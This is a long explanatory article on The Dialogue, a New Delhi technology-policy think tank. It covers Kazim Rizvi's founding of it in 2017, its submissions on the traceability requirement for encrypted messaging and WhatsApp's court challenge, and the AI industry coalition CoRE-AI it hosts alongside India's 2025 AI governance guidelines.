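# The Dialogue: the founding and growth of Kazim Rizvi's technology policy think tank in New Delhi

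## Kazim Rizvi and the founding of The Dialogue in 2017

The Dialogue is a think tank in New Delhi that works on technology policy, meaning the laws and regulations that govern personal data, online platforms, telecommunications and artificial intelligence. Kazim Rizvi founded it in June 2017. Rizvi, a lawyer, had worked for a member of parliament and then in communications at the British High Commission. The Dialogue's staff write research papers, send comments to ministries and regulators, and hold meetings for officials, companies and academics. Since July 2024 it has also hosted a coalition of companies, universities and research bodies on AI.

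### Think tanks and public consultation in India

A think tank researches public policy and tries to inform or influence the people who make it. India has had think tanks since the 1950s. Yamini Aiyar, a former head of the Centre for Policy Research in Delhi, told the Council on Foreign Relations in an interview that they arose because Indian universities, unlike American ones, had no policy research centres. She said think tanks gave academics and practitioners a place to do that work together.

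Much of whatever influence they have comes through public consultation, in which a ministry or regulator publishes a draft and invites written comments or holds meetings on it. No general law requires Indian ministries to consult. A 2014 government policy asks them to publish draft laws for at least thirty days, but practice varies. Most drafts on digital technology come from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The ministry writes a bill or asks a committee to write one. Companies, trade associations, campaign groups and researchers then comment, and the ministry may revise the text before taking it to the cabinet and Parliament. The process is shorter for rules under an existing Act, which the ministry issues itself and lays before Parliament afterwards.

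The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) has a more formal procedure with two rounds. As the digital-rights group SFLC.in explains in *Our counter-comments on the TRAI Consultation Paper on Privacy, Security and Ownership*, TRAI publishes the comments it receives and then invites replies. This lets a small organisation answer a large one in public.

In February 2022, TRAI was considering rules for content delivery networks, the groups of servers that keep copies of web content close to users so that it loads faster. The Internet Service Providers Association of India had complained that global networks dominated the Indian market. The Dialogue's *Counter Comments* (2022) replied that nobody had shown dominance as defined in the Competition Act of 2002, and that the competition authority had not investigated the matter. It also noted that the association itself had argued in a 2017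 TRAI consultation that such networks needed no regulatory oversight. On other points it agreed with industry bodies, for example in treating falling prices as a sign of competition.

### The privacy judgment and the data protection bill

Two months after the founding, nine judges of India's Supreme Court unanimously held that privacy is a fundamental right, which created much more work for everyone in technology policy. Vasant Dhar's *Who Controls Your Data?* (2018) dates the ruling to 24 August 2017. The case, *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, grew out of a retired judge's challenge to Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity system. The government had argued that the constitution does not protect a right to privacy.

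The judgment matters to policy researchers mainly because it provides a test for almost any government proposal that touches personal data. Under the Puttaswamy test, as lawyers call it, the state may restrict privacy only if a law authorises the restriction, the aim is legitimate, and the means are proportionate to that aim. PRS Legislative Research notes in its brief on the later bill that the Court also treated "informational privacy", or control over one's own data, as an essential part of the right to privacy. According to Businessworld, the judges recommended that the government write a statute to protect it.

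The government had already set up an expert committee in July 2017, under former Supreme Court judge B.N. Srikrishna, to study data protection and suggest a draft bill. The committee published a white paper of its provisional views in late November, called for comments, and held meetings in January 2018. Critics objected to its membership and to how little it disclosed about its work. Businessworld reported that the committee gave no information on how many comments it had received or what they said. Without such information, researchers studying consultation in India can show that an organisation sent comments, but often cannot show that anyone acted on them.

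The committee gave MeitY its draft on 27 July 2018. The draft set out rights and duties in the use of personal data and proposed a Data Protection Authority to enforce them. SFLC.in, which had commented on the white paper, called it a good start but far from perfect in its *Brief analysis of the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018*. MeitY then opened its own consultation. Four researchers, Bailey, Bhandari and colleagues (2018), summarised their submission in *Response to the Draft Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018*. Parliament did not pass a data protection law until August 2023, after the government had withdrawn one bill and written another. For most of six years, companies and officials therefore had a draft to argue over and reason to want people who could read it closely.

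The Dialogue's founding predates both the committee and the judgment, which came after June 2017, so it was not a response to either. The only connection is that the Puttaswamy case had been before the courts since 2012, and anyone who followed technology policy could see a ruling coming. The judgment's effect on the organisation's later work is easier to trace. The Dialogue's *Expert Stakeholder Consultation Report on the Indian Encryption Debate* (2021) opens its recommendations by arguing that a legal duty to build backdoors into encrypted messaging, or to trace who first sent a message, fails the Puttaswamy test and needs rethinking. The Dialogue's 2022 reply to TRAI also cites the case as a ground for doubting a proposed system for managing consent to the sharing of telecom customers' data.

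### Rizvi's career before 2017

Rizvi trained in law. The Indianaut Podcast's *The Dialogue Founder Kazim Rizvi*, Inc42's *Kazim Rizvi* and a Berlin Science Week speaker biography all describe him as a lawyer by profession, but none mentions practice in court or at a firm.

The fullest account of Rizvi's next jobs is his contributor biography at People Matters. According to the biography, he worked in the office of the parliamentarian Jay Panda and then led energy policy communications at the British High Commission in New Delhi. Crayon Data's *In conversation with Kazim Rizvi on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows* (2018) lists the same two jobs in the same order. The two texts are nearly identical, down to the misprint "think-think" for "think tank", so both outlets probably printed a paragraph that Rizvi or The Dialogue had sent them, and they are better counted as one source.

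Two British High Commission press releases confirm that Rizvi worked there. One, dated 14 March 2016, lists him as a contact for media queries about a British visitor's programme, which included a conference on climate finance and the launch of a report on rooftop solar power (British High Commission, 2016). An earlier one, on a minister's talks about energy and climate change, also lists him and mentions Narendra Modi's forthcoming visit to Britain, which took place in November 2015. Rizvi was therefore in the post by the autumn of 2015 and still there in March 2016, fifteen months before the founding of The Dialogue. The subjects of both releases fit the energy brief in his biographies.

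Rizvi worked in Baijayant "Jay" Panda's office before his time at the High Commission, so no later than 2015. Panda then sat in Parliament for the Biju Janata Dal, a regional party that governed the eastern state of Odisha and had broken with the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in 2009. Panda is now a senior figure in the BJP, which governs India, but he joined it only in March 2019, so Rizvi's job with him was not an early tie to that party.

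*Kazim Rizvi*, an unsigned profile on me.sh, lists a law degree from Christ University and a public affairs job at the public relations firm Edelman. It also connects his work for Panda with an organisation called Swaniti Initiative. These details are plausible, but they need checking because the profile reads like machine-written text and none of the other biographies include them.

The better evidence suggests that Rizvi came to The Dialogue from a parliamentary office and a diplomatic communications team, not from a university or an established research institute. That background may help explain why The Dialogue made meetings and public debate part of its work alongside research from early on.

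### Founding date and legal form

The June 2017 founding date comes from a late source, a press release in which the software company SAS (2024) announced that it was joining the AI coalition. The date appears in a closing paragraph about The Dialogue. Companies normally take such paragraphs from the organisation concerned, and this one also repeats The Dialogue's claim to a place in a University of Pennsylvania ranking, so it is best read as The Dialogue's own statement. The Dialogue's *Submission to TRAI's "Consultation Paper on Regulatory Framework for Over-The-Top (OTT) Communication Services"* (2019), a file dated 8 January 2019, had already given 2017 as the founding year. An organisation is unlikely to mistake its own founding year after eighteen months, and nothing contradicts June.

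It is less clear exactly what was founded in June 2017. Neither document gives a registered name, a legal form or a co-founder, and the biographies name only Rizvi as founder. "Founded" could refer to registration, the first publication or the start of work.

Non-profit bodies in India usually take one of three forms: a public trust, a society, or a company under section 8 of the Companies Act of 2013. A section 8 company must file its accounts and the names of its directors with the Registrar of Companies, where anyone can inspect them for a fee, while the disclosure duties of trusts and societies depend largely on the state. Inc42 gives Rizvi's title as Founding Director, which would suit a company but doesn't establish that The Dialogue is one, since think tanks of every legal form have directors.

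### Original purpose and first form

Rizvi has discussed the origins of The Dialogue in an episode of The Indianaut Podcast, which also covered the role of think tanks in India and how to start a career in public policy. The last page of the 2019 submission to TRAI contains an early statement of purpose, in which The Dialogue calls itself "an emerging public-policy think-tank" that wants to "drive a progressive narrative in India's policy discourse". It hopes to do this by encouraging well-researched debate and a better-informed citizenry, and by working with government, academia, civil society and industry.

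Almost any policy institute could say that. The list of subjects is more informative because it includes strategic affairs, sustainability and development as well as technology. The Indianaut Podcast describes Rizvi's interests similarly, with energy in place of sustainability. The Dialogue aimed to be a general policy institute, and the interest in energy matches Rizvi's earlier work at the High Commission.

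Inc42 calls The Dialogue a "horizontal institution", apparently meaning that it worked across sectors, and lists three activities: policy research, public discourse and capacity building. Public discourse meant events and discussions, which also fed into research. For example, The Dialogue based its 2021 encryption report on three expert consultations held with the security conference Nullcon between October 2019 and February 2021. Capacity building is the usual term in Indian policy circles for training, but the biographies do not describe what The Dialogue offered under that name.

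In practice, technology quickly became the main focus. The introduction to Crayon Data's December 2018 interview mentions only technology policy as the subject of Rizvi's projects at The Dialogue. The submission to TRAI, which followed within three weeks, is an example of the early research. In November 2018, TRAI had asked whether "over-the-top" services such as WhatsApp and Skype, which carry calls and messages over the internet, should need licences like those of the telecom operators they were taking business from.

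The Dialogue opposed licensing communication apps. It argued that the Telegraph Act of 1885 lets the government license those who establish, maintain or work a telegraph, whereas app makers only use a network that someone else runs. Telecom operators pay licence fees, but they get exclusive rights to spectrum and phone numbers in return. The Dialogue also argued that licensing would burden start-ups most, and that communication apps can't be clearly separated from other services, since online games, shopping apps and Google Docs all let their users chat. It proposed to TRAI lightening the rules for telecom operators, leaving online services to MeitY or the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, and replacing the Telegraph Act.

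The point about drawing lines is the strongest of these, because it holds whatever one thinks of the telecom companies. The Dialogue also argued that apps and phone services are not substitutes because they move data over networks in different ways. This argument is weak, because whether two services are substitutes depends on what customers do, and The Dialogue itself noted in the submission that operators' voice revenues had plummeted and that customers preferred messaging apps to text messages. It also mistakenly listed the "CLOUD bill" among the data protection laws that already bound online services, apparently meaning the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which deals with police access to stored data.

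In September 2020 TRAI advised against regulating these services for the time being. The Dialogue had wanted this result, as had many others. The campaign group Internet Freedom Foundation had sent its comments on the same day as The Dialogue, 8 January 2019, and two weeks later sent the reply it describes in *We send counter-comments to the terrible proposals of Telecom Companies* (2019).

The Dialogue later narrowed its broad list of subjects. Its column at the legal publisher SCC Online, also called *The Dialogue*, covered topics ranging from privacy, encryption and online safety to financial technology and online gaming, but not energy or strategic affairs. Its later research verticals, standing teams that each cover one policy area, had a similar range.

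## Research verticals, leadership and staff

The Dialogue's early biographies describe the organisation mainly through its founder. People Matters credits Rizvi himself with its research projects and public discussions, and describes him as a prominent speaker at other civil society groups' meetings. Standing teams came later, and the descriptions that The Dialogue and its staff have given to publishers and conferences provide a rough chronology.

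### From a list of subjects to standing teams

The Dialogue's broad 2019 agenda, which included strategic affairs and sustainability, had narrowed within a few years. *How India's original traceability requirement acts as a back-door to E2E encryption*, an Analytics India Magazine article published after WhatsApp sued the government in May 2021, lists The Dialogue's fields as intellectual property, data protection, geopolitical analysis, internet governance and cybersecurity. Of these, only geopolitical analysis is close to the earlier interest in strategic affairs. A journalist wrote the article, so the list shows what The Dialogue had become known for, not necessarily how it organised its staff.

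The description of The Dialogue's column at SCC Online mentions a 2021 ranking, so it dates from that year or later, but it may be older or newer than the magazine's list. Besides privacy, encryption and online gaming, it lists e-commerce, health technology, "FemTech" (technology for women's health), the future of work and intermediary liability (when a platform is legally responsible for what its users post). These were topics for articles, and a small think tank is unlikely to have had a separate team for each.

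AI is on neither list, although Rizvi had discussed it in an interview as early as December 2018. In a column for Entrepreneur, "The Importance of Data in Artificial Intelligence", he argued that progress in AI needs easier flows of data across borders. He had thus addressed AI for some years before The Dialogue gave it a vertical, which existed by 2024.

### Programme heads and staff

Kamesh Shekar's job titles show the change most clearly. Shekar studied at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences and the public policy school Takshashila Institution, and worked in communications at Dvara Research before joining The Dialogue. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, had made Shekar a fellow, and its biography lists Shekar as a senior research associate at The Dialogue. By January 2023, when the computing association USENIX held its Enigma conference on security and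 privacy, Shekar led a Privacy and Data Governance vertical.

Shekar was probably promoted in 2022. Tech Policy Press' *Kamesh Shekar* gives the new title and describes the Internet Society fellowship as current, while the USENIX biography describes it as past. If both texts were accurate when published, Shekar took over the vertical during the fellowship and before the conference.

A 2024 speaker biography for 4YFN, a start-up event in Barcelona, described Shekar as leading both the privacy vertical and a separate AI vertical. Shekar had already researched AI governance as a senior research associate, along with surveillance technology and misinformation. The AI vertical probably grew out of the privacy team's work.

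Jameela Sahiba, a lawyer by training, is the other person the biographies connect with AI. Tech Policy Press' *Jameela Sahiba* lists Sahiba as Senior Programme Manager for the AI vertical. The text mentions CoRE-AI, the AI coalition that The Dialogue hosts, so it dates from July 2024 or later. Sahiba may have succeeded Shekar, but the two titles are compatible, so Sahiba may instead have managed the vertical's projects under Shekar's lead.

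Rizvi has led The Dialogue throughout. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, still gives his title as Founding Director, and lists him for a panel in September 2025 on how the United States could bring developing countries into an AI alliance. The latest dated evidence for the verticals is Shekar's 2024 biography, so who leads each of them in 2026 is unconfirmed, as is the number of staff. Speakers usually write their own biographies, so these are good evidence for titles but poor evidence for whether a vertical has two people or ten.

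### Reports, responses, columns and roundtables

The Dialogue publishes its longest work as research reports, such as the 2021 report on encryption. Its consultation responses, such as the February 2022 reply to TRAI on content delivery networks, are narrower and follow a regulator's timetable. It reaches lawyers and business readers through columns. Rizvi's "Why the New E-Commerce Policy Needs a Re-Look", also in Entrepreneur, probably dates from 2019, when the government published a draft national e-commerce policy. The Dialogue also holds roundtables with outside participants, such as the encryption discussions with Nullcon that began in October 2019.

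### The demand to trace messages

The argument over encryption became urgent while those discussions were still going on. On 25 February 2021 the government announced new Information Technology Rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000. Section 79 of the Act protects intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's content, from liability for that content, and the rules attach new conditions to this protection. Platforms with more than 5 million users in India must appoint a compliance officer, a contact person for the authorities and a grievance officer.

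Rule 4(2) also requires large platforms that mainly offer messaging to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message if a court or the government orders it. When a message comes from abroad, the first person to send it within India counts as the originator. A company that does not comply loses its protection and could face criminal action over what its users send, according to Tech Observer's *WhatsApp moves Delhi High Court to challenge new IT rules* (2021).

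The government had serious reasons for wanting to know who first sent a message. *Understanding the Encryption Debate in India*, a 2021 paper by Burman and Jha for the think tank Carnegie India, lists terrorism, false news and crimes against women and children among the problems that officials cited. False and offensive posts had sometimes led to lynchings. From 2015 the government had repeatedly proposed that messaging services give agencies readable copies of messages on request, but had withdrawn the proposals after strong opposition. Asking only for the first sender was a smaller demand. Burman and Jha nevertheless criticise the government for lumping together aims that may call for different policies.

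The difficulty comes from how end-to-end encryption works. The recipient's app has two linked keys. It shares the public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps the private key, the only one that can unlock it. The messaging company passes on text it cannot read. If the recipient forwards the message, the app locks it again for the next person, producing unreadable text that looks nothing like the first. The company cannot tell that the two have the same content, let alone who wrote it.

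The rules do not specify a solution to this, but the Internet Society's *Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Environments* (2024) describes two that the government has proposed. One relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that an algorithm computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter, as from "Hello" to "hello", gives a completely different one. Each phone would compute a hash of every message before encrypting it, and the company would store the hashes in a library. If the police later brought the company a message that had set off a riot, it could compute the message's hash and search the library for the earliest sender.

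V. Kamakoti, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, proposed the other method. The app would attach the originator's encrypted identity to each message, and the company would hold the decryption key. Users could mark a message as not for forwarding, and anyone who forwarded it anyway would become its originator.

### Rizvi's argument from data minimisation

Rizvi told Analytics India Magazine that he objected to the library of hashes. Platforms would have to store "a fingerprint of all messages sent by the citizens of India", together with the senders' details. He argued that this violates data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. He cited India's draft data protection law and the Puttaswamy judgment as sources of the principle. He also said that a leak of the library could harm national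 security as well as users' privacy.

The argument works because nobody knows, when someone sends a message, whether the police will later ask about it. The company must therefore fingerprint every message, and nearly all of them will be from people no one suspects of a crime.

The Internet Society points out that anyone with access to the library could compute the hash of a common phrase and find everybody who had sent it, even though no formula turns a hash back into the original text. It also argues that tracing would fail, because each hash would depend on the encryption keys of the sender and the recipient, so a forwarded copy would not match the original. The first objection applies to a design that hashes only the text, which makes tracing possible but guessing easy. Including the keys makes guessing harder, but it raises the second objection because copies no longer match. With either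 design, a small edit or a screenshot would defeat the search.

Data minimisation is a weaker objection to Kamakoti's method, because the method needs no central library of messages. Forgery is the bigger problem, since someone with a modified app could attach another person's identity to a message and leave the police with false encrypted evidence against an innocent user.

A supporter of tracing could also argue that hashes are no different from the call records that Indian telecom operators must already keep for all their customers, though investigators will want only a few. Rizvi's best answer is that call records show who rang whom but not what they said, whereas a hash that someone can guess reveals the content. His argument from data protection law is also weaker now, because the Act that Parliament passed in 2023 allows companies to process data to meet a legal duty to disclose information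 to the state. His constitutional argument remains, especially the requirement that a restriction on privacy be proportionate.

Proportionality depends partly on whether the state could reach the same end less intrusively. Rizvi proposed metadata, the information about a message other than its content, which platforms could hand over when the police present a warrant. Burman and Jha's comparison of messaging apps suggests that this would work much better for some services than for others. WhatsApp collects its users' phone numbers, contacts, group names, device types and IP addresses, while Signal records little more than the dates of a user's registration and last connection. Metadata is also more useful for finding out whom a suspect talked to than for tracing who started a rumour that thousands of people passed on, the case the government most often had in mind.

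Rizvi also predicted that criminals would move to unregulated apps if they learned that a large one was no longer secure. The police would then lose even the metadata, while law-abiding users stayed under surveillance. This argument is persuasive for organised groups, which can choose their tools, but less so for people who spread rumours in family or neighbourhood groups, because they need to use the same apps as their audience.

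The Dialogue made a fuller case in a joint study with DeepStrat, a security consultancy. *Analysing the National Security Implication of Weakening Encryption*, by Azad, Venkatanaryanan and colleagues, drew on interviews with veterans of the police, the intelligence agencies and the military. It concluded that tracing originators is technically infeasible without breaking end-to-end encryption. The interviewees were well chosen, since a ministry can't easily dismiss retired intelligence officers as privacy campaigners.

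According to Azad and colleagues' *Executive Summary & Recommendations*, current and former intelligence officers described a serious lack of capacity to analyse metadata, or even to make good use of decrypted messages. A backdoor would therefore help investigators less than the government hoped, and Rizvi's alternative would also be of limited help until the agencies trained more people. The study recommended a national survey of what investigators need, surveillance reform, a pause in laws hostile to encryption and a plan to develop encryption technology in India.

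The Dialogue's conclusion suited WhatsApp, the company with the most to lose, which is one reason to ask who funds the think tank's research. Most specialists held the same view. Burman and Jha report that most experts knew of no way to weaken encryption for the police without weakening it for everyone else.

### The government's reply and the court case

WhatsApp went to the Delhi High Court in May 2021, as the deadline for complying with the rules arrived. It asked the court to declare Rule 4(2) unconstitutional and beyond the government's powers under the Information Technology Act, according to Oneindia's *Delhi HC asks Centre to respond to pleas by FB, WhatsApp*. It also asked for protection from criminal liability if it did not comply.

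MeitY called the last-moment challenge unfortunate. The ministry said that it respected privacy but that no fundamental right is absolute. It said it would use the rule only for serious offences, such as threats to national security or public order, rape and child sexual abuse material, and only where less intrusive means would not work. It considered WhatsApp responsible for finding a way to identify an originator while protecting privacy.

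This reply does not answer Rizvi's main point. The ministry's safeguards limit when officials may ask for a name, but under the hashing proposal the company would have collected hashes of everyone's messages long before anyone asked. Leaving the technical solution to WhatsApp also assumes that one exists, which Rizvi and most of the experts denied.

The case has moved slowly. On 22 March 2024 the Supreme Court transferred challenges to the rules from several other High Courts to Delhi to be heard together. At a hearing that April, WhatsApp's advocate, Tejas Karia, told the judges that "if we are told to break encryption, then WhatsApp goes", as Maktoob Media's *We will leave India if told to break encryption* reported. When the judges asked whether any other country had considered the issue, WhatsApp's side answered that no such rule existed anywhere, "not even in Brazil", according to Udayavani's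 *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024).

In October 2024 the court and the lawyers agreed to hear WhatsApp's case last. According to SFLC.in's *Constitutional Challenges to the Information Technology*, a running account of the litigation, the judges would first hear the challenges to Part III of the rules, which covers digital news and streaming, and then those to Part II, which covers intermediaries and includes the tracing requirement.

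By January 2026 Karia was a judge of the same court, sitting on the bench that had the cases. On 8 January 2026, the Delhi High Court's order in *Foundation for Independent Journalism & Ors. versus Union of India & Anr* sent all 24 cases to a bench without him, for listing on 16 January. The order includes no reason for the transfer, but Karia's earlier work for WhatsApp is the obvious one. In August 2026, more than five years after WhatsApp filed its petition, the case was still pending, according to *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To- End Encryption?* (Naregal, 2026), published on the legal news site LiveLaw.

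## CoRE-AI, the AI coalition that The Dialogue hosts

In July 2024 The Dialogue launched the Coalition for Responsible Evolution of AI (CoRE-AI), and as its secretariat it runs the coalition's daily business. The members include companies that sell AI and would have to obey any Indian law on it. In its work on encryption, by contrast, The Dialogue had argued in its own name, alone or with a research partner.

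### Launch and members

CoRE-AI started with more than 30 members. The Hindu's *Google, Microsoft, Infosys, IIM B and Indian AI startups* lists eight of them: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Indian IT company Infosys, the business school IIM Bangalore, Ashoka University, and the startups CoRover.ai, which created BharatGPT, and Beatoven.ai, which works on AI music. BOOM's *India's CoRE-AI Coalition Unites Tech Giants And Academics To Promote Responsible AI* and CDO Magazine's *Google, Microsoft, Infosys, Academics, and Startups Form Coalition to Foster Responsible AI* (2024) list the same members in similar wording. The list probably originated with The Hindu, which had an interview and a statement from the coalition.

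Dixit (2024), in *CoRE-AI*, a report for Business Today, names two members of the coalition's executive committee. Suparna Singh, chief executive of the startup Frammer AI, called for incentives for AI innovation in India. Sangeeta Gupta, chief strategy officer of NASSCOM, the main trade association of India's software industry, called for conditions that make it easier to adopt AI. Both come from industry, and it is unclear whether a university or research body also has a seat.

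S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant at MeitY, sent a video message for the launch. He said that the world expected India to lead on the use of AI, especially on behalf of developing countries, and that the "Government welcomes support, and interventions from a wide range of players". He was confident that CoRE-AI would contribute to this goal. The message was useful publicity for a new coalition, but Krishnan welcomed input from anyone with relevant information and did not promise to consult CoRE-AI in particular.

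CoRE-AI's launch was well timed. In March 2024 the cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission, a ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) programme to build up the country's AI industry. That same month, MeitY had told online platforms to get its permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public, but it dropped the requirement about two weeks later after startups protested. The launch reports do not mention this episode, but it gave small companies a reason to want a regular way of reaching the ministry.

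### What hosting the secretariat involves

Running a coalition's secretariat differs from think tank research, in which a researcher chooses a question, weighs the evidence and signs the conclusion. The secretariat recruits members, calls meetings, prepares agendas, drafts papers and takes the agreed view to officials. Google and a small startup must both be able to accept its papers. A ministry may give these papers more weight because many organisations support them, but they are also likely to be vaguer than research papers, since the easiest way to settle a disagreement is to leave the point out.

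CoRE-AI's members can be far apart on issues such as copyright. Beatoven.ai was among the first companies certified by Fairly Trained, a non-profit that vouches for AI companies that obtain consent for their training data. Google has lobbied governments for exceptions that would let developers train models on copyrighted work without permission. CoRE-AI could not take a clear position on copyright in a paper without disappointing one of them.

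As host, The Dialogue also has some power, because whoever sets the agenda and writes the first draft influences the result. The Dialogue also does its own work on AI, so officials need to know whether a paper on AI represents the think tank's views or those of the coalition's members.

CoRE-AI set up four working groups, on AI governance, human-centred AI, AI and innovation, and "DPI and AI". In Indian policy, DPI normally stands for digital public infrastructure, such as Aadhaar and the payment network UPI. Dixit describes the "DPI and AI" group as one on data protection and privacy, which may be a misreading of the initials.

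The American software company SAS joined on 30 September 2024, when the coalition had more than 35 members. The company's announcement is the best available account of what membership involves. SAS said it would take part in the working groups and help develop models of AI governance. It also offered the experience of its Data Ethics Practice, a team it founded in 2021. Jameela Sahiba, who works on AI at The Dialogue, welcomed the company on behalf of the secretariat.

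The announcement does not mention a fee, a code of conduct or any check on how SAS builds its products. Press releases seldom mention fees, but SAS would probably have advertised a code of conduct if it had accepted one. Membership therefore appears to have meant taking part in discussions, at least in the first months. SAS gained a say in any common position and a public association with responsible AI, while CoRE-AI gained expertise and another well-known member.

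### Aims and output

The coalition told The Hindu that it mainly wanted to create public trust in AI through voluntary industry guidelines and standards, "robust" regulatory frameworks and partnerships between government and business. It also listed fairness, transparency and privacy among its concerns. It favoured a "principles-based approach", which uses broad principles and risk assessments instead of detailed rules for every kind of AI.

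CoRE-AI also wanted the government to hear how companies, universities and startups thought AI should be regulated. According to CDO Magazine, it intended to study how market forces affect the adoption of AI and to press for clearer rules that would give startups confidence. Startups have the most to gain from this part of the plan, because Google and Microsoft have policy staff in Delhi who can ask for their own meeting with MeitY, while a company with a dozen engineers usually can't spare anyone to read a draft rule. But the large members can also send someone to every coalition meeting, so they may end up deciding what it says on behalf of startups.

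Rizvi argued in Storyboard18's *The complexity and impact of AI* that the coalition was needed because developers, officials, academics and civil society groups were working on responsible AI separately, which leads to inconsistent standards and gaps in regulation. He said that bringing them together would spread good practice and help policymakers write better rules. CoRE-AI would also build a "comprehensive knowledge repository" on developing and using AI responsibly, with an emphasis on India's experience.

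This is a good argument for sharing technical knowledge. A startup that has found a way to test a Hindi chatbot for caste bias can save others months of work by explaining its method. The argument is weaker for regulation, where companies and campaigners often disagree because their interests conflict, which more meetings won't change. In his column, Rizvi counts civil society among the members, but none of the organisations named in the launch reports is a digital-rights campaign group.

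Rizvi cited two foreign models, the Partnership on AI and the AI Alliance. Large American technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and it brings together companies, academics and civil society organisations. Rizvi placed the AI Alliance in Britain, although IBM and Meta launched it in December 2023 with members in many countries. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit with its own board and staff, whereas CoRE-AI depends on the staff of a think tank that has other work to do. This arrangement made CoRE-AI cheaper to start but makes it easier to neglect.

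It is much harder to establish what CoRE-AI has done since. The latest available membership figure comes from SAS' announcement. There is no confirmation that the coalition has published its voluntary guidelines or the knowledge repository, or that it responded to consultations or held events in 2025 and 2026. CoRE-AI may have done more than the public evidence suggests, since working groups often meet in private and a secretariat can brief officials without publishing anything. But voluntary guidelines are of little use unless companies outside the coalition can read them, and a code meant to build public trust needs to be published.

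### The AI governance guidelines of November 2025

CoRE-AI had a chance to influence policy six months after its launch, when a government subcommittee published a draft report on AI governance on 6 January 2025 and MeitY invited comments. The ministry received more than 2,500 submissions. In July it appointed a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, to review them and write the final version. MeitY released the final version on 5 November 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office.

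In *India AI Governance Guidelines*, Ravindran and colleagues (2025) advised against a separate AI law for now, arguing that existing laws can deal with many of the risks. For example, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code cover using a deepfake to impersonate someone, and consumer law covers misleading advertisements for an AI service. Regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India would supervise AI in their own sectors. Ravindran and colleagues also said that companies should adopt voluntary principles and standards, publish reports on the risks of their systems and give people a way to complain about harm.

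The guidelines create no new legal duties. Rahul Matthan, a lawyer who sat on the committee, stressed that they are recommendations, which the government may carry out as it thinks appropriate (*India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*, Mint column, 2025).

The guidelines include most of what CoRE-AI asked for in 2024. The committee relied on seven principles. The first is that trust is the foundation of AI adoption, and another, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution when other things are equal. The committee proposed a risk assessment framework based on evidence of harm in India. It also told regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary, which should reassure the startups that protested in March 2024.

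In other respects the committee went further than the coalition's published aims. It recommended a national database of AI incidents and graded liability based on a company's function, the level of risk and whether the company took due care. It also said that sectoral regulators might later make some voluntary measures mandatory. This gives companies a strong reason to help write voluntary codes, since regulators can easily adapt a code that most of the industry already follows.

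The similarity is poor evidence that CoRE-AI influenced the guidelines. The committee adapted its seven principles from a Reserve Bank committee's August 2025 report on AI in finance. Much of the technology industry also preferred voluntary measures to a new law, so the guidelines might well have looked the same if CoRE-AI had never existed. The committee described the submissions only by type of sender, such as think tanks and industry associations, so it is unclear whether The Dialogue or CoRE-AI sent one.

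A seat on the committee or a citation would be better evidence, but nobody from The Dialogue was on the committee. The first fifty or so endnotes cite several Indian research bodies, including Carnegie India, the Centre for Communication Governance and the Aapti Institute, but nothing by The Dialogue. A published submission would also help. The Centre for Internet & Society, another Indian research organisation, published its comments on the January draft, so anyone can check which of its suggestions reappear in the final text.

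NASSCOM has a much clearer claim to influence. Ravindran and colleagues cite its *Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India* as their example of voluntary principles that a company can adopt. Debjani Ghosh, who sat on both the subcommittee and the drafting committee, led NASSCOM until 2024. In 2026, IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reported that NASSCOM was also on the government's new Technology and Policy Expert Committee, along with the Data Security Council of India and a hardware manufacturers' association. IAPP does not list The Dialogue as a member, though its list may be incomplete.

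A NASSCOM executive sits on CoRE-AI's executive committee, which may give the coalition an indirect route to the government. But NASSCOM does not need CoRE-AI to reach MeitY, and NASSCOM's playbook already does what CoRE-AI's planned guidelines were meant to do. The coalition would have to offer something else, such as advice for very small companies or agreement between businesses and academics on a disputed question.

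Critics' objections to voluntary measures apply to CoRE-AI's approach as much as to the government's. An article in The Wire argued that "innovation over restraint" puts speed ahead of precaution and people's rights. It noted that the Internet Freedom Foundation and others had asked during the consultations for binding duties on high-risk AI and stronger protection against surveillance and discrimination. The objection is most persuasive where the state uses AI, such as in policing or welfare. An industry code does not bind the welfare office, and someone who loses a food ration because of a faulty algorithm can't switch to another provider.

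Supporters reply that heavy rules would hurt Indian companies before they can compete abroad. One told DW, the German broadcaster, that light regulation would also help India build talent and technical knowledge. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the research firm Digital Futures Lab, told DW that the guidelines do not explain how India will achieve its goals, such as making data easier to use and share. Startups need these details at least as much as they need freedom from licences.

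### International events and the 2026 summit

The Dialogue's staff also speak about AI abroad. Kamesh Shekar spoke at a start-up event in Barcelona in 2024. On 16 September 2025, Rizvi joined a panel organised by the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. The foundation wrote that a proposed AI alliance between the United States and developing countries would benefit both sides and contain China's technological influence.

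The description starts from American interests, with developing countries as possible partners. Rizvi's column about CoRE-AI started instead from India as a leader among developing countries in responsible AI. The two goals are compatible if India can use American chips and models while making its own rules, but they conflict if joining the alliance means accepting American positions on regulation or trade with China. The listing shows that Rizvi took part but not which view he defended.

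The India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the largest AI event near The Dialogue's office. It followed government summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. *From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026) recounts that the Bletchley Park summit concentrated on the extreme risks of advanced AI, while the Paris summit had a broader agenda that included the public interest and access to infrastructure. The Paris agenda was closer to CoRE-AI's interests.

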